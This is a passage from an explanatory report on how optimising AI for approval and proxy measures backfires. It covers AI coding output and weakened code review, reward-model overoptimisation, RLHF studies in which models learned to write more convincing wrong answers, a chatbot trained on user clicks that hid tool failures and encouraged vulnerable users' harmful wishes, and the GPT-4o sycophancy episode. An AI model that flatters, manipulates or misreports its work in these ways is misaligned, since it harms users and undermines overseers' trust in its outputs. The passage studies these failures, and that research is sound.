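| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

The contrast between commits and releases is a little smaller than it looks in the table. Demirer and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, so the releases row excludes those agents. Without them, commits rose to 2.4 times their earlier level.

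Developers who adopt a new tool are often starting a burst of work, which could inflate all of these numbers. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools that don't use AI. The jump in activity after adoption mostly faded within weeks. The lasting rise in commits was 23% for one tool and zero for the other, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

They attribute the pattern to a human bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the project and decide that it's ready, so much more code adds little unless those people can do more as well. The pattern could appear even if the code is good. A team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year however much code it writes, though each version may contain more. Still, the table is a good reason not to measure progress in lines of code, especially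 since AI agents tend to write verbose code.

App stores give a rough idea of whether people use the additional software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 in 2023 to about 13,000. But each month's new apps got no more total ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier ones had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

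Many of these apps may be working programs that nobody wanted, which would be a clear case of passing the visible test without serving the purpose. They may also be good apps that nobody found, because people's attention doesn't grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and they measured quality only through ratings and downloads.

### A company that made pull requests the target

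In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. This is close to a natural test of Goodhart's law. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

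| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, apparently without developers gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The check on size is the least convincing, since verbose code would also make pull requests longer, and He and colleagues say none of their checks measures what the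 added code accomplishes.

Quality held up, as far as He and colleagues could measure it. The share of pull requests that *revert*, or undo, an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against a sudden collapse in quality, and they fit Demirer and colleagues' findings better than they might seem to. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests about doubled, and the gains in their data shrank at later stages, which He and colleagues didn't measure.

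There are several things that merges and reverts can miss:

- A merge means less when the standard for merging changes. By the end, much of the code reached the product after an automated review and no human one.
- Programmers revert a change only if someone notices the problem and undoing the change is easier than patching it. A clumsy design that slows everyone down for years may never cause a revert.
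- The check on bug fixes covers only fixes by the same author in the same repository, so it misses a colleague who cleans up the mess.
- Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The clearest harm was to code review. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while its pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, which implies that about nine times as many went through with no human review. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts something like this, because engineers split their time between writing and reviewing code, and the target counted only what they merged. But AI would have produced more code to review even without a target, so we can't say how much of the change the target caused.

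It's unclear how common this is elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI, and finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8 points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a minority of prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in its open-source sample, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review.

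*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more reassuring. It finds that most projects merge almost nothing unreviewed and that review of agents' work is improving. However, projects that do skip reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes, probably because they regarded tests as low-risk. That view is reasonable for a single change, but a team that relies on tests to judge its code has to know that the tests are sound. If an agent wrote both the function that averages star ratings and its two tests, and nobody read either, the passing tests would be much weaker evidence that the function works.

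### Documents that leave the work to the reader

Documents have no equivalent of a test suite, so readers have even less to judge them by. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index found that users questioned Claude less when it produced work that looked finished, and they may then send that work to someone else.

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, use the name *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, so that the recipient has to do the thinking. Their figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers by BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Of those surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took about two hours on average to deal with. According to The Decoder, respondents estimated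 that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop.

Nobody looked at the documents, so the survey measures how often people believed a colleague had sent them thin AI work. Respondents may have blamed AI for ordinary bad writing, and they will have missed thin work that fooled them. There is also no figure for how much time people lost to poor memos before chatbots existed.

BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The yearly figure works only if the monthly one applies just to the 40% of employees who received workslop, since $186 a month for everyone would come to about $22 million a year. In a follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) blame management rather than the technology. BetterUp has a commercial interest in that diagnosis because it sells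 leadership coaching.

In a newer survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient, who then had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the task. One complained of polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Labelling the work as AI-generated and asking the recipient to verify it didn't necessarily help, because another respondent saw this as a way of handing over the job. This percentage is lower than BetterUp's, but the two aren't comparable, since describing a problem is different from saying that it happened last month.

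This evidence is also self-reported, and it is much weaker than METR's evidence on code. In a comparable study of documents, specialists would take reports that colleagues had accepted and check them against the sources, without knowing who or what wrote them. Human reports that had already proved useful would serve as a baseline. The study would also measure the hours that recipients spent on corrections, instead of relying on their memory.

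Interviews and comments can still show how the problem works. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a project lead describes AI-written meeting notes that left out assigned tasks and invented others. Such notes may encourage people to skip meetings, which leaves fewer who could notice the mistakes.

Readers may also change the cues they rely on. Polish is now a poor sign of effort, as *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues for research papers, so some readers look for signs that a person was involved. Those signs are also easy to fake. One worker in *The Fabricated Front* edits AI-written reports to sound human before he sends them to colleagues. He removes filler and perhaps adds a grammatical mistake, though he says it might be simpler to write the reports himself.

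## Training experiments: what models learn from users' approval

Someone who accepts a thin report because it looks finished mainly causes trouble for herself and her colleagues. If a company trains a model on her approval, her habit also affects the answers other users get. Researchers can study this effect by training a model on a reward they choose and comparing its outputs before and after.

### How a habit gets into a model

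Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate medical summaries and choose the one with more references 60% of the time. A reward model that learns to predict their choices will score that summary 0.405 higher, because a lead of 0.405 in the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 60% chance of being chosen.

Training maximizes the score rather than reproducing the raters' 60–40 split, so it can turn a mild preference into something close to a rule. Suppose half of the original model's summaries have many references, and the developer subtracts a penalty of 0.1 for each unit of KL divergence to limit drift. The model with the best score after the penalty then has odds of including many references that are e^(0.405/0.1), or about 57, times the original odds. About 98% of its summaries will have many references.

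Users then judge the new summaries. Almost all the summaries have plenty of references, so the votes depend on the remaining differences, which could be in accuracy or just in the number of references, such as thirty versus twenty. The company trains on these votes too, and the cycle repeats.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise for a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers, at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the true score changed.

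One of their methods was best-of-n selection, which causes a drift of

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ten drafts therefore give a drift of about 1.4, and 60,000 give about 10. If d is the square root of the drift, the true score follows

true score = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. The table shows this pattern with invented constants, where α is 1 for both scores and β is 0.25 for the true score and 0.05 for the reward model's.

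| Drafts | Drift (KL) | Reward model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 2.66 | 0.66 |

With these constants, the true score is highest at about 150 drafts. Someone who picks among four gets nearly two-thirds of the possible gain and stays far below the number at which more drafts would lower the true score. Modest selection has also worked well in practice. OpenAI tested it on WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, and found that picking the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning. Even picking the best of four noticeably increased people's preference for its answers.

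Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit well when they tested it on up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell, following the formula d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty on drift had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at a given amount of drift, although this may depend on the training settings.

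The fall in the true score also shows that the mildest kind of Goodhart effect is not the whole explanation. If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, as in the example of picking the best of ten, the true score would have kept rising.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

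Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, but newer ones seem to behave similarly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They studied how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, as well as on the permitted drift, K. It grew roughly in proportion to

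√(min(log M, K))

More data helps slowly because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and, if quality is normally distributed, the best of those answers will on average be no more than about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. When data is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. The amount of drift worth allowing also grows only with the logarithm of M, so a developer who allows more drift without collecting much more data risks over-optimising.

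In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the "true" score came from a model that had learned from people's comparisons. The experiment measures how well a small reward model copies that model's scores, but doesn't test whether those scores are right.

### Biases that reward models add

A reward model can also exaggerate its raters' tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for biases towards length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can accidentally change other things, so they compared each exaggerated answer with a second rewrite that removed the exaggeration, instead of with the original.

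For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. Four open reward models and three chatbots acting as judges then evaluated the answers. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed on more than half of the pairs.

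Lists gave a different result. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from people's on only about 15% of these pairs. People evidently like lists too, and the reward models reproduced that preference fairly accurately, whether or not a list was the best way to explain the subject.

People favoured the flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models favoured it about as often. The chatbots favoured it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with chatbots to save money may therefore get a more flattering model.

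Some of these biases probably come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. People's preference for jargon was therefore slight, yet the reward models favoured jargon much more often than people did on the test pairs. One possible reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real knowledge. A reward model that learns this association will overrate jargon added to an answer without any added knowledge.

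To correct the biases, the team added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses. The average gap between how often models and people favoured exaggerated answers then fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, did not drop. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two measures can differ because a model can favour jargon as often as people do but on different pairs. For example, if people and a model each picked the jargon version at random half of the time, their rates would match, but they would still disagree on half of the pairs.

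As with style control in arenas, this correction covers only the features that someone has thought of.

### Training that made errors more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on imperfect approval makes people worse at judging its outputs. People judged outputs from before and after the training, on tasks with known answers. The two models had about 7 billion parameters each, which was small at the time, and both are now several generations old.

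The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The *general* one had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, and the *task-specific* one from people's judgements of arguments about such questions.

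The second task was programming. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues saw that people often judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. Full correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

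The shop owner who tested her averaging function on two sets of ratings checked her code in much the same way. If the training reward had been based on her two tests, a function that returned the median would have received the full reward.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid both groups more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them which outputs came from the trained model.

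| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Part of this may come from the scoring, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so an evaluator who was unsure about a right answer was marked wrong.

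Laziness doesn't seem to be the cause, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible evaluators don't account for the result either, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, which made the outputs more accurate and raised the false positive rate much less than the imperfect rewards did. This suggests that the damage came mostly from what the training rewarded, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make errors more convincing.

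The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading questions, the original model sometimes cited irrelevant evidence or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily find its error because the program was clearly structured.

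### A dispute about the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the study and found a serious problem with the reading task. The reward models scored each argument without access to the passage, using only the question and the two possible answers, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct.

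The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86–88% as insufficient. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

They then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

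Chandna and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original failure. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, the way it had in the original setup. The full text therefore seems to explain most of the improvement in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts explain why accuracy stopped falling.

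Wen's team replied that the limits were part of the design, because human raters also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward models, which resemble a user who never opens the references, but a weaker one of cutting the passages for the answering model, because that left it with little to learn except how to persuade. The paper also didn't mention these limits.

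For these reasons, the reading results can't show that ordinary RLHF fails to make answers more accurate. They do show that when training rewards arguments without regard to truth, people accept many more wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the false positive rate in the repaired setup is unknown. It could have risen even if the model became more accurate, because the remaining errors could have become more convincing.

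The programming result is better evidence about users' habits, because its reward imitated what evaluators did and checked at least some of what the program had to do. But the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, so we don't know how much this mattered. The result also depends on one small model and ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

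Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that it has led deployed systems trained on users' feedback to do so. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how much this happens in ordinary training on paid annotators' ratings.

### Training on thumbs-up clicks

Carroll had already co-led a study of users' feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. The updated model then talked to more users, who judged its new replies.

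| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encouraging the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Hiding the error | Claiming success, ignoring the failure, or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Getting the user to try it, because the simulated user then enjoyed it | Leaving out the drawbacks |
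| Questions about politics | Agreeing with the user | Agreeing strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of these conversations, but it learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds. The booking case matches the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which training selects for errors that raters can't see.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward these behaviours, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned them. In a more informative experiment, only some of the users in the therapy setting responded this way. Even when these were just 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice.

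A hypothetical example shows why the other 98% of users offered so little protection. Suppose that encouraging a harmful wish raises approval from 40% to 90% among vulnerable users and lowers it from 80% to 20% among everyone else. A model that encouraged such wishes in all users would lose almost 58 points of average approval. If it could tell the groups apart and encouraged only the vulnerable users, its average approval would rise by one point, from 79.2% to 80.2%. Training would reward this targeting, and the company would see its approval figures improve slightly.

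The simulation made the groups easy to tell apart because the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users may give weaker or more ambiguous signs. The simulated users' behaviour is also an assumption. Williams and colleagues say only that a minority of real people might plausibly give such feedback in some settings, and they call the advice setup unrealistic. Sharma and colleagues found higher thumbs-up rates in Claude conversations with disempowerment potential, which makes the assumption about a minority more believable.

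Neither of the two remedies tested worked reliably. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety evaluations, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

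### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved real users, when OpenAI counted 500 million a week. The company began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it on Friday. On Sunday night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In its second account of the episode, OpenAI said the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the new signal from users' clicks had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

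OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but such changes could still do harm together. Suppose that a flattering reply loses 2 points on the primary signal and gains 3 on users' feedback. If users' feedback makes up 25% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.75 points. If it makes up 50%, flattery raises the total by 0.5 points. Two changes that each added 25 percentage points to the weight on users' feedback, starting from zero, would therefore look safe when tested alone, but together they would reward flattery.

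OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch covered subjects such as maths, coding and general chat, but no launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. During hands-on testing, some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

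In the trial with users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. The update had just started to optimise for the same kind of clicks. A good result on them was therefore weak evidence that the replies were better, since a model that had learned to flatter would also have done well.

OpenAI then said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the trial figures looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It planned to give users more control, for example through a choice of default personalities.

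OpenAI still considered the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may give one because the answer is correct or only because it is welcome. This could be a reason to use thumbs-down clicks mainly to find failures and to be more careful about rewarding models for thumbs-up clicks, though OpenAI didn't propose this.

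OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should make flattery less rewarding when it leads to decisions users later regret, but not when they never discover the harm.

GPT-4o's flattery, the extra goodbyes from Meta's model, and the broken tool calls from Cursor's were all fairly easy to notice. Invented references and subtle bugs are harder to spot, so companies' own reports probably understate how often training on approval makes answers worse.

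## Interface trials: making the wanted quality cheaper to check

Users often miss invented references and subtle bugs because finding them takes longer than they are willing to spend. A designer can cut that time without retraining the model, for example by showing the source passage for each claim. Researchers have tested several such aids on people, using models that are several generations old. Those models' error rates are out of date, but people's reactions to the aids have probably changed less.

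### What counts as success

An aid works if it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones, so that they accept more of the right ones, fewer of the wrong ones, or both. An aid that doesn't do this may still be worth having if it saves time. Ratings of trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes for measuring either benefit, because people can give high ratings to a tool that misleads them.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it. A designer who chose between the two chatbots by users' reported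 trust would have picked the one that promoted conspiracy theories.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to compare pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. For one pair, the AI tool tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, and only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. Yet the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable, and the AI tool's users enjoyed the experience more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

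An aid also adds something visible to the output, which can itself become a surface cue. Links raise trust slightly even though people seldom open them, and coloured highlighting also changes trust. A list of passing tests or a critique that finds no faults could reassure someone who doesn't examine it. So a trial of an aid has to include wrong outputs and measure how often people accept them.

### Links from claims to evidence

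A language model normally writes every number in a summary itself, and it can get any of them wrong. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had the model write placeholders instead. Each placeholder names a cell in a data table, such as the visiting team's points, and an ordinary program fills in the value. Readers can hover over a number to see which cell it came from.

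The program can't miscopy a value, though the model can still name the wrong cell. This was rare in summaries of 20 basketball games, where three of the researchers judged more than 99% of the references correct. Adding references after the model had written its text, by searching the table for matching numbers, got at most 46% right, presumably because the same number often appears in several cells.

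The team then asked 60 people to check four summaries each against the game's statistics, two with links and two without. The researchers replaced one number in some summaries with a similar number from another cell, and paid participants extra for correct verdicts. People found the errors equally often either way, but took 20% less time with links.

The links didn't improve discrimination, but they reduced the work of checking by 20%. That saving matters more outside the experiment. Participants were there to check and earned more for doing it well, whereas an ordinary user gives up when checking becomes tedious, so less work might persuade her to check more. The links might also lead her to check less, because they made participants 5% more confident in their verdicts without making the verdicts any better.

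A correct link also leaves the words around it unverified. Suppose a summary says that a player led his team with 30 points. The reader can confirm the 30 by following the link, but has to check the rest of the column to find out that a teammate scored 34.

### A medical summary as claim-and-passage pairs

The same idea can work for prose if each claim comes with the passage that is supposed to support it. Consider again the user with a four-page medical summary and twenty references. Suppose that it makes 40 claims of about 25 words each, and that each paper is 6,000 words long. These figures are invented, and the times assume that she reads 240 words a minute:

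| What she reads | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 papers | 120,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 40 claims, each with 200 words of the paper around the key passage | 9,000 | 38 minutes |
| 40 claims, each with a 60-word passage | 3,400 | 14 minutes |
| 6 of those short pairs, flagged by a checking program | 510 | 2 minutes |

She could search the papers instead of reading them in full, but she would still have to find the right place 40 times.

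The short pairs would reveal a wrong dose or a claim that goes further than its source. They could omit a caveat that the longer extracts would show, for example if the passage reports a benefit and the next sentence limits it to patients under 60. She couldn't learn from either format that the summary had left out an important trial, or that a cited trial was badly run. If she started to treat "all 40 claims supported" as meaning "reliable", she would still be using a proxy, though a better one than a count of references.

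An ordinary program should copy the paired passages from the papers, because a model could invent a quotation that fits its claim. Even when the quotations are real, it matters who chooses them, because a model trained on approval might learn to pick the most supportive sentence and leave out the caveat that follows.

The last row of the table adds a program that compares each claim with its passage and flags those that don't match. Search Arena used an AI model this way to study citations, and a similar check could run for readers. Suppose that four of the 40 claims are unsupported, and that the program flags three of them along with three sound ones. If the user reads those six pairs carefully, she removes three errors in two minutes. But she will miss the fourth if she takes the absence of a flag as approval. For a dangerous treatment, it would be worth spending the other twelve minutes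 to read the remaining pairs.

### Tests that ask what the user meant

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that narrows down candidate programs by asking the user about tests. The user describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs and tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then shows the user a test and asks whether the program she wants should pass it. It discards the candidates that conflict with her answer and may then ask about another test.

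TiCoder chooses its question by scoring each test. It divides the candidates into those that pass the test and those that fail it, and the score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. With five candidates, a two-to-three split scores 0.67 and a one-to-four split scores 0.25. An even split is best because either answer removes about half the candidates.

TiCoder might ask the shop owner who wanted an average of star ratings whether ratings of 5, 5 and 2 should give 4. If she said yes, it would discard any program that returned the median. It probably wouldn't ask about a product with no ratings if every candidate program crashed on that input, because it doesn't count crashes when scoring a test, so the test would score zero. Since TiCoder bases its questions on disagreements among the candidates, it can miss a mistake they all share.

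Fifteen programmers tried the method on three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. One assistant showed only the five programs. The others first presented two tests and asked the programmer either to judge a proposed result or to supply the result.

| | No tests | Judging a proposed result | Supplying the result |
|---|---|---|---|
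| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 5.5 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Mental effort and strain, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The gain from judging proposed results is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The gain from supplying results isn't statistically significant, and neither are the differences in time. Both kinds of test made the work feel easier.

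Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to choose from. Correct answers to the tests eliminated one or two wrong programs, which raised the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That increase is far too small to explain a score of 84%, so the tests probably also helped people evaluate the remaining programs, perhaps by drawing attention to unusual inputs. But the researchers chose tests they knew would eliminate at least one wrong program, and tests in everyday use may not eliminate any.

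One task showed a weakness in asking people to approve proposed results. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the right result for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the result said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people might also have agreed if the assistant had wrongly proposed 3. A proposed result is easier to judge than a whole program, but people can still accept a wrong one because it looks plausible.

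One wrong answer discards every correct program. If a user answers each question correctly 90% of the time, a correct program has a 73% chance of surviving three questions and a 59% chance of surviving five. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want users to be able to skip questions. In their larger test, with a simulated user who always answered correctly, the share of problems for which the system's top suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five questions, though real users would presumably gain less.

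The method suits small functions, where a test is an input and a result. But a coding agent may change several files at once, and testing those changes can require an elaborate set-up. Fakhoury and colleagues accept that their questions may not help when users can't judge the tests.

### Marks on the parts most likely to be wrong

A user with five minutes to check a long output needs to know where to look. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so one obvious approach is to mark the words with the lowest probabilities as the least certain.

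*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with marking the parts that programmers were most likely to change. Thirty programmers each had ten minutes to correct each of three faulty programs by OpenAI's Codex model, one without marks and one with each kind of mark. To find the parts that people change, the researchers had asked six other programmers to correct each program and marked the tokens that at least four of them had edited.

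| | No marks | Low-probability tokens marked | Commonly edited tokens marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Marking low-probability tokens didn't help. Marking commonly edited tokens made people faster than marking low-probability ones, but its speed advantage over no marks was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

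A correct token can have a low probability when the model has many good options, as when it names a variable. In the study, marks on low-probability tokens often fell on correct keywords such as "if" and "return" but missed a misnamed function. Programmers seem to have noticed this, and didn't follow just any highlight. Marking low-probability tokens raised the share they changed only from 23% to 26%, while marking commonly edited tokens raised it from 47% to 65%.

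The more useful marks were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already worked on the same programs. A commercial tool would have to predict edits from other people's work on other code, and would surely be less accurate. Even these marks could mislead. In one program, deleting the single marked character was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in a case they didn't cover. Three of the nine people with that mark submitted the faulty version, as did two of the eleven without marks. These numbers are too small to show whether the mark made people stop looking too soon.

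Spatharioti and colleagues had more success with marks based on the model's own probabilities. In a second experiment, 120 people compared cars using a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw no marks, another saw red marks on measurements to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green marks on the remaining measurements. On the task where the tool tended to make a mistake, 26% of people without marks chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with only red marks and 58% of those with both colours.

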